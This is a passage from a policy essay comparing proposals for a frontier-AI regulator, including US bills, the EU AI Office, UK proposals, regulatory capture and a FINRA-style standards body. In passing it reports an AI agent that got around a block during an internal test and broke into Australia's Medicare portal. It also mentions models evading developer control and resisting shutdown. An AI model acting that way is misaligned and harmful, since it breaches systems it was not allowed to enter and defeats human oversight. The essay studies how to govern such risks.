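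An office within an existing department could open sooner than a standalone regulator and use its host's powers. The memo mentions the Commerce Department and the FTC as possible hosts. But the host might steer the office towards its own priorities, and other agencies might stop treating the office as neutral. The Commerce Department, for example, also exists to promote American business.

A unit in the president's office would be more neutral, but it couldn't regulate companies directly. The memo compares it to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, which reviews other agencies' draft rules. The Super Intelligence Force is a temporary version of such a unit, and it can't regulate companies directly either.

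One concern in the memo is that two layers of review would be slow, and that the second reviewer might approve the first one's work without checking it. This is a sensible concern in case C, where a hiring tool might go to the AI authority and then to an employment regulator. It matters much less for loss of control, because no other regulator covers that risk. For a risk that no existing agency is responsible for, the main drawbacks of a standalone agency are the money and the years it takes to build.

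The memo also warned that an executive agency can't compel an independent one to follow its guidance, or the other way round. President Trump's February 2025 order on how agencies interpret the law may have narrowed the divide between the two kinds of agency, at least while he is in office.

Staffing involves similar trade-offs. Permanent employees have fewer conflicts of interest but cost more, and they can lose touch with what companies are doing. Fellows on short postings bring recent knowledge, but a fellow might later join a competitor of the company whose secrets she reviewed. Part-time contractors are cheaper but may not have enough hours for a complex review. A federally funded research centre, which works mainly for the government, would keep its expertise from one case to the next, but according to the memo it might not save any money.

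A regulator of frontier models seems to need a core of permanent staff, because contractors may not be available at short notice when a developer reports a dangerous test result.

### What the American proposals would do

**The AI Safety Review Office.** U.S. Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* in December 2024. The bill would create an office in the Commerce Department to design a test for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. Developers would have to run the test and submit the results before releasing a model. The head of the office, a Senate-confirmed under secretary, could prohibit the release if the safeguards were too weak. Anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model could go to prison for up to 10 years.

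The bill authorised $50 million and let the office hire up to 50 people outside the usual civil service rules on pay and appointment. Eight existing bodies, including the health department and the NSA, would each have had to lend it at least one employee for a year or more. This is a practical way to get biologists and AI specialists working together. However, the bill barred the office from requiring tests for any other kind of risk, so nobody would have been responsible for loss of control unless it took the form of, for example, a cyber attack.

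**Warner's AI Risk Board.** Senator Mark Warner's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate bill from July 2026, would create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board with no power to block a model. The board would sit within the standards institute NIST, with members chosen by five agencies and outside experts, some of them from AI companies. It would decide how to test whether a model poses a serious risk, and would write best practices.

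The bill's strongest provision is a separate rule requiring developers to give the NSA access to a frontier model, including its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), at least 21 days before release. A company that refused would face fines of at least $100,000 a day after a one-week grace period. But the security guidance resulting from the NSA's tests would be voluntary, so a developer that provided access on time could still release the model even if the guidance was alarming.

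The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is a bill that relies on private inspectors. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it in July 2026 with the Democrat Lori Trahan and others. The bill's strictest rules cover developers with revenues above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years. These companies would have to hire an "independent verification organisation" licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

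The verifier would see unredacted records, question staff and report at least every six months. It would also examine models that a company uses only internally, which the 2024 bill did not cover. If the verifier concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use, and companies that disobeyed would face fines of up to $10 million a day.

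The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a kind the bill lists, such as unusual help with a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's control. The Medicare breach came nowhere near these figures, so the Secretary could not have used it as grounds to halt OpenAI's tests.

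The bill's reporting rule might have helped. It would require developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident", including "loss of control", within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened. OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August, so its report would have been due by about 14 August, 27 days before it emailed Services Australia. But the bill doesn't define loss of control, and OpenAI might have argued that an agent getting around a block didn't count. The report would also have gone to the US government, which the bill wouldn't have required to notify the Australian government.

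In 2026 Anthropic shared its own draft bill with members of Congress. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), outside evaluators would review the largest developers and report imminent risks to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The thresholds for halting a model resemble those in the FRONTIER Act, but the department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to order the halt. A judge is a useful check on a minister who wants to punish a disfavoured company, but the judge would need to understand a technical dispute very quickly, probably with the developer's own experts on one side.

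**The Sanders–Casar agency.** Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that the bill would prohibit the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency existed to protect the public. Under the other proposals, companies could keep developing advanced AI while the government hires staff and writes rules. This bill would make them wait, which would give the industry a strong reason to want the agency open soon, though perhaps also to want it weak.

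The bill's criteria for superintelligence include the ability to speed up AI research, get into secured systems without authorisation and keep running when a human tries to shut the AI down. If getting into secured systems without authorisation were enough alone, the agent that entered the Medicare portal might qualify, although few researchers would call it superintelligent.

| Proposal | Trigger | Power | Decision-maker | Appeal |
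|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Review Office | Notice that a developer plans a release | Prohibit the release | Under Secretary of Commerce | A second review, or an appeal to the Commerce Secretary, within 90 days |
| Warner's bill | A planned release | Demand access; fine companies that refuse | NIST's director refers cases to the Attorney General | Developers can contest registration and have 7 days to comply |
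| FRONTIER Act | Imminent catastrophic risk | Suspend or restrict development, release or internal use | Commerce Secretary | Hearing at the department, then a federal court |
| Anthropic's draft | Near-term risk of mass casualties or over $1 billion of damage | Halt release or use | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | The judge rules before any halt |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Advanced AI development | Pause until an agency exists; ban superintelligence | Congress, through the law itself | Court challenge to the law |

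Other members of Congress would put different agencies in charge. Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after certain incidents, which companies would have to report within 15 days. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill covers only systems offered to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. The Hugging Face attack and the Medicare breach each began inside a test of an unreleased model, so the bill could fail to cover the kind of accident that inspired it.

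Representative Pramila Jayapal proposed a standalone agency with far wider powers. Under the framework she released on 1 October, a National AI Charter Authority would license AI companies roughly as the government licenses national banks. A company worth $1 billion or more would need approval from Congress, and high-risk systems would need federal approval before release. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) notes that the framework doesn't define an "AI company". That is a serious omission because every company that meets the definition would need a charter to operate.

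The bills could also conflict. The FRONTIER Act makes the Commerce Secretary's emergency orders the only way for any federal body to halt a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, unless another law expressly refers to that section of the Act. If Congress also passed Lieu's bill without such a reference, a developer could argue in court that Homeland Security's shutdown orders were unenforceable.

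### The bills' prospects

None of these proposals had become law by the start of December 2026. Romney's bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. Warner's was with the Senate Commerce Committee, according to Policy Soup's *S. 5061 (119th) Legislative Design*, and Lieu's was with the House Homeland Security Committee. In mid-November, Crowell & Moring counted 11 co-sponsors from both parties for the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic's proposal was still a private draft.

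A Senate draft bill would also impose a duty of care on AI companies, override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models. Stan (2026) described it in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, based on a Reuters report in September.

The House plans changed after the midterm elections. On 19 November Trahan released a detailed outline that would keep state laws that offer stronger protections than the federal law, whereas the FRONTIER Act would override many state rules on developers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not accepted the changes. Her outline would also require audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement.

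On the same day, two Democrats and a Republican published a separate plan, announced in the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Like Trahan's, it was an outline, not a bill.

Every bill that hasn't passed will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The new Democratic majorities, which Lau and colleagues put at no fewer than 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, should make it easier to pass a bill. But overriding a veto takes 290 votes in a full House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators.

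President Trump has given little sign of wanting a strong regulator. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that in September he called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax". Creating a dedicated American regulator before 2029 therefore probably requires a bill that he is willing to sign. He seems more likely to sign one that creates an office in the Commerce Department, whose secretary he appoints, than one that creates an independent agency.

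### The EU's AI Office

The European Union has gone further than any American proposal. The European Commission, the EU's executive, set up its AI Office in 2024 and acts through it to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The Commission's power to enforce these rules is exclusive, so a French or Irish regulator can't penalize a developer for breaking them.

All providers of general-purpose models must document how their models work and publish a summary of the training data. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Providers of these models must test them for systemic risks, reduce those risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents.

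These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission's enforcement powers started only a year later. It can now:

- demand documents from a developer
- test a model itself or appoint experts to do so
- require a developer to reduce a serious systemic risk
- restrict a model's sale, or have it withdrawn or recalled
- fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

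Companies can challenge fines before the EU's Court of Justice. Under the five-part definition of ownership, the Commission has a mandate, a right to information and authority to act, but it is less clear whether it has the money and staff. In 2025 the Commission said that the AI Office had more than 125 employees, a large team compared with most safety institutes. But the office also promotes AI research, supports European companies and helps carry out the rest of the AI Act, so only some of them supervise frontier models.

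The AI Office's accountability is also mixed. The office is part of the Commission and has no separate legal existence, so the 2023 options memo would class it as an office within a department. The European Parliament can question the responsible commissioner, but the Commission also wants Europe to have a successful AI industry and negotiates trade with the United States, where most leading developers are based. A commissioner might hesitate to recall an American model during a tariff dispute, even if the office's scientists recommended it.

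Before its enforcement powers began, the office mostly produced guidance. It organised the drafting of a code of practice, published in July 2025, which developers can follow to show that they comply. The code's safety chapter lists loss of control, the most important risk without a clear owner, as a systemic risk, alongside chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks and harmful manipulation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. This work was useful, but it isn't evidence of how the Commission will behave when a large developer resists an order.

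National authorities remain responsible for most uses of AI. They are to enforce the rules on high-risk systems such as hiring software, so case C would stay with them. If a problem in a hiring tool seems to come from the underlying model, they can ask the Commission to use its powers. The AI Office supervises some products directly, when the same company makes both the model and the system built on it. A board of national representatives helps keep the authorities consistent, and an independent scientific panel can alert the office to a dangerous model.

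This division follows the argument's premises quite closely, since the central body handles risks that arise in the model and national authorities handle risks that arise in its use. The hard cases will be those that involve both. For example, if a Spanish employer adapted an American model with its own data and the result was biased, the Spanish authority would have to work out whether the employer or the developer had introduced the bias.

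It is also uncertain whether the EU's AI Act covers case A. The Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, but developers of the riskiest models must manage risks throughout a model's life. If a company's unreleased model broke into a European health portal during an evaluation, the company could dispute which rule applied.

### Proposals in the UK

The best-known British proposal is the Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill from Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer. It would create an AI Authority, which would coordinate existing regulators more than it would regulate AI itself. The Authority would check that those regulators take account of AI, keep their approaches consistent, review whether current laws are adequate and look for gaps in responsibility. It would also accredit independent auditors. The bill passed the House of Lords in 2024 but fell when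 Parliament dissolved for the general election. Holmes reintroduced it in March 2025.

An authority with a legal duty to look for gaps might well have noticed that nobody was responsible for loss of control. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum has no such duty. But the AI Authority would then have had to ask ministers to fill the gap, because the bill wouldn't let it halt a frontier model. The bill also lacks government backing, and few private members' bills become law without it.

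In September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single AI regulator. The committee approached AI through human rights, which brings in discrimination and privacy as well as physical danger. A regulator with that scope would cover case C, where the first premise of the argument is weakest, and would overlap with the Information Commissioner's Office and the Equality and Human Rights Commission. Ministers could reduce the overlap by limiting the new body to general-purpose models, as the EU has largely done with its AI Office. The committee would then get a single regulator for frontier AI, but not for all AI.

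### Case B under two designs

Suppose an American developer finds that its new model gives novices real help with a biological weapon. The company still wants to release the model because it thinks its filters will block dangerous requests. The AI Safety Review Office and the FRONTIER Act would handle this very differently.

Under the 2024 bill, the developer would first run the government's test, which compares what a person could do with and without the model. The office would have 90 days to review the results and could draw on biologists from the health department. If the under secretary thought the filters inadequate, she could prohibit the release without having to show that an attack was close. She would have to notify the developer within five days.

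The design has some surprising gaps, however. The 2024 bill allows the office to review a model but doesn't require it to. The bill also doesn't expressly make the developer wait for the review to finish before releasing the model, although the Commerce Secretary could set timetables by regulation. And because a review begins when a developer gives notice that it wants to release a model, the office would have no clear way to recall one that later proved dangerous.

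Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer would not need permission. Its verifier would have to spot the problem, judge it an imminent catastrophic risk and alert the Commerce Secretary. The bill defines "imminent" more broadly than everyday English does, to include a risk that is already present. The Secretary could then issue a provisional order, effective as soon as the company received it. The order could cover the whole model or only certain users and uses, so the Secretary might let hospitals keep the model while the public lost access.

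A provisional order would last at most 45 days. The developer could ask for a hearing within 10 days, and the Secretary would have 30 days to decide. A final order would then last 90 days and could be renewed as often as the facts justified. To keep a model off the market for a year, the Secretary would need a provisional order, a final order and three renewals, with new written findings for each renewal. This is a reasonable protection against orders staying in force because the Secretary has forgotten about them, but it also gives a well-funded developer several chances a year to wear the department down.

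The 2024 design is better for dangers that a test can reveal before release, and the FRONTIER Act is better for those that emerge later or inside the company. Catching dangers before release matters most when a developer plans to publish a model's weights, because no order can retrieve copies people have already downloaded. Congress could combine the two designs by requiring developers to wait a few weeks before each release and letting the government issue emergency orders at any time.

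Both designs depend heavily on one official's judgement. Under the 2024 bill, if the under secretary wrongly approved a model, other agencies could still use whatever powers they had. The FRONTIER Act's exclusivity rule would prevent even the president from stepping in on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Health officials who thought the Commerce Secretary had misjudged a biological threat would have to change the Secretary's mind or hope that the president replaced the Secretary in time.

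## Regulatory capture and industry-funded oversight

If one official can keep a model off the market, the companies that build models have a strong incentive to win that official over. Regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates rather than the public interest, is an old objection to putting a single agency in charge. It became more pressing in July 2026, when the head of Google DeepMind proposed a standards body for frontier AI that developers would fund.

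### What counts as capture

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the classic account of regulatory capture, the economist George Stigler argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation, which then works mainly for the industry's benefit. Established companies may want subsidies or fixed prices, and they often want rules that keep newcomers out. American air travel is a standard example. The Civil Aeronautics Board never approved a new trunk carrier (a major long-distance airline) in 40 years, according to *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), a Townhall opinion article.

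Stigler's theory is easy to overuse, since almost any rule helps some company. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a stricter test in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). Under their test, anyone who alleges capture should:

1. Say what the public interest requires, in terms that others can dispute.
2. Show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest.
3. Show that the industry intended this and took steps that could plausibly have caused it.

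Under this test, neither ignorance alone nor taking good advice from a company counts as capture. Carpenter and Moss also distinguished strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than having no regulation, from weak capture, which reduces the benefits of regulation without eliminating them. Weak capture is a reason to repair a regulator, though critics often treat any sign of industry influence as a reason not to create one.

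### How companies gain influence

The most visible route to regulatory capture is the movement of staff between a regulator and the industry it oversees. An official who hopes to work for a developer has a reason to stay on good terms with it. Such moves are hard to avoid in AI, because few people outside the companies understand frontier models well.

Companies can also influence what a regulator knows. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that policymakers who recognise their own ignorance turn to the dominant technology companies, which have an interest in the answers. Australian officials knew nothing of the Medicare breach until OpenAI wrote to them, which showed extreme dependence on a company for information, though not capture.

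Money can reach officials through campaign donations, or reach an agency through the fees that make up its budget. A shared outlook is harder to detect. Officials may come to admire the people they regulate and adopt their assumptions without hoping for any reward.

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) examined the channels AI companies were using to influence policy in the United States. The researchers held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, mostly with American academics, think-tank experts and congressional staff, and excluded anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models. The interviewees picked from a list of possible channels the ones they thought mattered most in AI policy.

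| Channel of influence | Interviews that identified it (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Steering which problems and remedies officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying and private meetings | 13 |
| Influence on academic research | 10 |
| Managing information, usually by withholding it | 9 |
| Deference to technical experts and prominent executives | 7 |
| Influence on the media | 7 |

These counts show how often experts raised a channel, but they don't measure how much it changed policy. Steering the discussion is probably the hardest channel to police, because a company doesn't need to lobby against a rule that officials never consider. A former congressional staffer said companies prefer to argue over technical details, where officials are at a disadvantage.

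Only three interviewees discussed the use of AI policy to affect competition, although Stigler's theory would lead us to expect fears of rules that shut out competitors. One of the three thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a training run costs a billion dollars. Most interviewees feared weak rules or none at all, and most did not think companies had already captured American AI policy.

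The sample was small and partly a convenience sample. The interviewees named 14 goals for AI regulation, and only preventing harm came up in at least half of the interviews. This makes the first step of Carpenter and Moss's test difficult, because people who disagree about what regulation is for will also disagree about whether someone has captured it.

Later work expresses more alarm. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI companies' control of the public narrative and of regulation threatens the rule of law. In an example relevant to case C, the hiring system, *America's AI Governance Crisis Is a Democracy Crisis* (MacCleery, 2026) says that more than 150 industry lobbyists apparently worked to weaken Colorado's AI Act, which lost its duty of care and its ban on algorithmic discrimination. Supporters of the changes could reply that the original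 law was too burdensome to serve the public interest. If this was capture, it happened in a legislature, so dividing enforcement among more regulators would not have prevented it.

### Is a single regulator easier to capture?

The objection to a single AI regulator has five premises:

1. It would watch only a handful of companies.
2. Those companies stand to gain or lose billions from its decisions, while each citizen's stake is small.
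3. It would depend on the companies for information and experienced staff.
4. The companies would have only one body to win over.
5. Several regulators, each with other industries to watch, would be harder to win over.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central regulator, also warns that groups whose income AI threatens, such as lawyers, media companies and the healthcare industry, might press such a regulator to protect them. A regulator could therefore serve private interests by being too strict as well as too lenient.

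The first two premises are largely true, but a handful of companies can want different things. In September 2026, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, proposed outside evaluators and a coordinated slowdown, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. David Sacks, the venture capitalist and former AI czar, replied that the two companies led the field and could slow down without anyone's permission. He wrote that insisting on their preferred rules would be "just another bid for regulatory capture" (quoted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026)).

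Either company could slow down, as Sacks said, but one that does so alone may lose customers to the other, and two competitors that agree to slow down together risk breaking competition law. There is therefore an innocent reason for wanting the government involved as well as a selfish one. Sacks also disputed the independence of METR, a non-profit that tests models and that Amodei had named as a possible evaluator, saying it was "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". Such ties would be a good reason to have a neutral body choose evaluators, although Sacks gave no example in his post of METR softening a finding.

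Opponents of regulation can also use the charge of capture to serve their own interests. *Reverse Regulatory Capture*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, describes this tactic, and Wei and colleagues also questioned the sincerity of some corporate accusations. An accusation may be true whatever the accuser's motives, but when a company complains that audits would crush start-ups, it is worth checking whether the proposal applies to them. The strictest rules in the FRONTIER Act, for instance, cover only very large developers.

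The last two premises depend on how well each regulator can resist capture. Suppose, for illustration, that the industry has a 30% chance of capturing a single specialist regulator. If there are instead two equally resistant regulators, and either can act alone, the industry has to capture both. The chance of that is 9% if the outcomes are independent (0.3 × 0.3).

Now suppose that neither regulator has its own AI experts, so each has a 60% chance of capture. The chance that the industry captures both is 36%, which is worse than the 30% chance with the single specialist. Two regulators are better than the specialist only if each has less than about a 55% chance of capture (the square root of 0.3). If both regulators had to agree before the government acted, even two as resistant as the specialist would give the industry a 51% chance of blocking action.

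The main reply to the objection is that scattered regulators without expertise may depend on industry even more than a specialist would. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees described racially targeted housing advertisements on Facebook and said that technology companies had broken old rules for as long as ten years, partly because enforcers did not understand what was happening. The public was no better protected than if industry had captured those enforcers.

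The legal scholar Rachel Barkow argued in *Insulating Agencies* (2010) that protecting agency heads from dismissal is not enough to prevent a well-funded industry from influencing an agency. She argued that other design features also matter, including a budget that doesn't depend on annual votes by legislators whom the industry lobbies, limits on the jobs officials can take afterwards, other enforcers who can step in, and the ability to publish research that makes a danger hard to ignore.

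Most of these safeguards would suit an AI regulator. Published test results would let outside researchers notice if enforcement became lax, though results for case B, the biological weapon, would have to stay secret. Restrictions on later jobs are more awkward, because a long ban on working for developers would put off many of the specialists the regulator needs. The regulator would probably have to pay them more.

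### The plan for a body like FINRA

On 14 July 2026, Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, published a framework for a Frontier AI Standards Body. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) explains that companies would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Participation would be voluntary at first and later become a condition of offering a model in the United States. Independent technical experts would sit on the board, the industry would fund the body, and the federal government would oversee it.

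Three days later, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan. According to Claims Journal, which carried the report, the new regulator would answer to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and the White House chief of staff was reviewing the proposal. The funding, the types of tests and the SEC's exact role were unclear. In June, export controls had led Anthropic to disable two models temporarily, and OpenAI had changed one of its own at the government's request. Both companies thought the government had gone too far. The plan would give them more predictable treatment and a larger role in setting standards.

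In early 2024, none of Wei and colleagues' interviewees thought companies were trying to capture AI policy through its governance structures. By July 2026, the head of a leading developer was proposing such a structure. This route to capture now deserves more attention, although a wish for predictable rules is not evidence of capture.

Both proposals took the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) as their model. FINRA is a private, not-for-profit organisation that writes rules for American brokerage firms, inspects them and enforces both its own rules and federal securities law. The SEC oversees it. FINRA can compel its members to hand over documents and give testimony. National Law Review's *FINRA Enforcement Review Calls for Major Reforms* reports that this power is so broad that an external review recommended new checks on it. An industry-funded body can therefore have a strong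 right to information and the authority to act.

Brokerage firms fund FINRA through fees. FINRA accounts for fines separately from its operating budget, which reduces any incentive to fine firms to cover its expenses. FINRA's *Election Notice* (2026) describes a board of 22 to 25 people: ten from the industry, the chief executive, and between 11 and 14 public members. The board appoints the public members from a list drawn up by its nominating committee, so the public has no direct say in choosing them.

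FINRA's public majority originated in a scandal. In 1996 the SEC found that Nasdaq traders had undue influence over FINRA's predecessor, which had failed to oversee them properly. Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026) reports that FINRA asked the SEC in November to let industry members outnumber public members by one or two seats. FINRA reportedly argues that it needs the industry's expertise and that selling Nasdaq in 2006 removed the old conflict of interest. If this account from a little-known site is right, FINRA is trying to weaken a main safeguard against capture while Washington considers copying FINRA's design.

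The Daily Upside's *Why FINRA Might Overhaul Its Arbitration System* (2026) cites an analysis that found that FINRA took 127 fewer formal disciplinary actions in 2025 than in 2024, while its actions against small firms rose by 27% to 103. FINRA may have treated large firms more gently, or small firms may have broken more rules. The article also notes that federal judges stopped FINRA from expelling a firm in 2024 because the SEC had to review the decision. An AI standards body that barred a developer from the market might face the same problem, so it would need a government agency that could review urgent cases quickly.

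The comparison with FINRA is weakest on funding. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, and few of them could threaten its budget by leaving. If six AI developers shared the cost of a standards body equally, each would supply about 17% of its income.

Nguyen and colleagues think the model could work, but only if its designers settle five questions first. Nguyen and Tabassi had both held senior government AI posts, at the NSA and the standards institute NIST.

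| Question | The difficulty | Their suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Companies would pay for judgements about their own models | Pay for safety specifications with non-industry money, and let industry fund shared testing tools |
| National security | Test results may be secret, and foreign spies will want them | Agree how to handle classified findings before the first one arrives |
| Legitimacy | Allies and the public may distrust an American industry body | Reserve seats for allied governments and public-interest groups |
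| Access and talent | Companies decide what evaluators see and employ most of the experts | Tie multi-year funding to guaranteed access, and create proper careers in evaluation |
| Measurement | The science is unsettled, and models change after a test | Certify monitoring and processes, and call early results provisional |

Nguyen and colleagues compare the plan to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond issuers paid for their own ratings. An agency that gave a poor rating could lose the customer to a rival. A single standards body would avoid this particular problem, though the licensed private verifiers in the FRONTIER Act might not. Nguyen and colleagues would still separate the people who write the specifications from those who run the tests, which is a good safeguard, but they don't say who would provide the non-industry money. Congress is the obvious source, and its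 annual budget votes would expose the body to the political pressure that worried Barkow.

Nguyen and colleagues also want evaluators to have access to models that companies use only internally. This would fix a gap in Hassabis's framework, under which models are reviewed 30 days before release. That timing suits case B, but it would have been too late for the Medicare breach, which happened during an internal test.

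The White House does not appear to have adopted the plan. In October, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reported that Jay Clayton, who leads the Super Intelligence Force, might permit industry leaders to set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security. Clayton knows the model well from chairing the SEC. Under its charter, the Force is meant to tackle threats from AI without rules so heavy that they hold back innovation or competition, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. This limit would guard against rules that protect established companies, but not against the weak rules that most of Wei and colleagues' experts feared.

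### The White House Accord

For now, American developers have an arrangement with less supervision than FINRA's. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's companies signed a voluntary accord that makes each company responsible for developing its technology safely. Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026) lists the accord's four layers of control: internal monitoring of models, an internal team that checks the safeguards, outside auditors, and an independent board committee that hears about problems and their fixes.

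The companies in the White House accord promised to work to ensure that their tools do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* (2026). But Trump called the agreement only "morally binding", and Senator Elizabeth Warren called self-regulation "a recipe for disaster".

The accord is self-policing because the companies run the controls and their own boards receive the results. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, accepts a narrow role for self-regulatory bodies but says they should not replace public oversight. The SEC oversees FINRA, but no agency has equivalent authority over the accord. Scott Kupor, one of the Force's vice-chairs, suggested in October that auditors could report to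 boards while officials kept the ability to verify compliance, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. That would be a substantial improvement if the government had a legal right to see the auditors' work.

The FTC might be able to treat a broken promise of outside audits as deceptive, but a company that hired a lenient auditor would be much harder to challenge.

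No one is responsible for some risks even if every signatory keeps its word. In late September, Anthropic and OpenAI alone were reportedly investigating tens of thousands of incidents, and the published summaries of the accord don't assign a government agency to decide which ones matter. If two companies' agents cause harm by interacting, each company could find that its own safeguards worked as intended. A developer that never signed has made no promise, which matters most in case B, where one careless company may be enough to cause harm. In case C, the accord includes no commitments for the employer who uses the hiring software.

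## Present-day harms and catastrophic risks in one agency

Even a regulator that no company has captured can suffer from mandate dilution, which means neglecting one duty because others compete for its attention. If one agency handled both biased hiring software and biological weapons, the daily work on hiring might leave too little time to prepare for an attack that may never come, or fear of an attack might lead the agency to neglect hiring.

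When an agency's mandate is diluted, new money tends to go to the duties that already get the most attention, whereas an agency that is only short of money does less of everything and is helped by a bigger budget. The two problems can look alike from outside, since in both cases officials will say that they didn't have enough staff. The last budget increase can help distinguish them. If the budget rose by a fifth and the neglected duty gained no staff, money was probably not the main problem.

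Governments differ on how far to combine present-day harms and catastrophic risks in one agency. Britain narrowed its testing institute's remit when it renamed the institute in 2025. China's internet regulator handles both AI safety and control of online content. In America, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal covers loss of control over AI as well as threats to jobs and civil liberties.

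### Why staff drift towards countable work

Economists explain this kind of neglect with the multitask model. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied an employer who wants a worker to do several things but can measure only some of them. They began with the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics fear that teachers will drill basic skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure.

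In a simple version of the model, a worker divides her attention between a measured task, t₁, and an unmeasured one, t₂. The burden of her effort is C(t₁ + t₂), which depends only on the total. The employer sees x = t₁ + e, where e is random error, and pays her αx + β, a fixed wage β plus a bonus of α per unit of measured output. An extra hour on the measured task earns her α on average, while an extra hour on the unmeasured one takes as much effort and earns her nothing, so with any positive bonus she spends all her time on the measured task. Without a bonus, she doesn't mind how she divides her time and will follow instructions, at least until the work becomes unpleasant. A flat wage can therefore be best when the unmeasured task is essential, even if the employer can measure the other one very well.

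In a hypothetical agency of 100 staff, 50 handle complaints about AI and 50 prepare for a rare disaster. Legislators judge the agency by results they can count, which preparation almost never produces. Each complaints officer closes five cases a month, for a total of 250. If the director moves ten people from preparation to complaints, the total rises to 300 and nothing visible gets worse. If she and her successors do this every year, after five years nobody will be preparing for the disaster.

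The public may lose a good deal. Suppose the disaster would cost $5 billion, and 50 people preparing for it reduce its yearly probability from 2% to 1%. They save an average of $50 million a year, or $1 million per person. If closing a complaint is worth $2,000 to the public, a complaints officer who closes 60 a year contributes $120,000 a year. But even if nobody prepares, a director who serves four years has a 92% chance (0.98⁴) of leaving office without a disaster.

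The result depends on four assumptions:

1. The two duties draw on the same limited attention, and work on one doesn't make the other easier.
2. One duty is much easier to measure than the other.
3. Rewards follow the measurements.
4. The director is free to move staff between the duties.

Any of these can fail. If engineers who investigate hiring tools learn techniques that also help them test for dangerous capabilities, rewarding one kind of work will help the other. Agency heads rarely earn bonuses. Congress can call them to unpleasant hearings, cut their budgets or narrow their remits, as Biber (2009) points out in *Too Many Things to Do*, but these incentives are blunter than the ones in the model. The drift could also go the other way. If ministers asked every week how many frontier models the agency had tested, the director might move staff off complaints, and the agency could test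 many models without being ready for an emergency.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also asked how an employer should divide tasks between two workers. In their model, each task should be the responsibility of only one worker, with the hardest tasks to measure going to one and the easiest to the other. This favours two agencies, or at least two divisions. But they treat the two workers' efforts as interchangeable, so a second worker in the model never notices what the first one missed. Their result therefore doesn't count against Landau's argument for overlap.

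### Evidence from agencies with several goals

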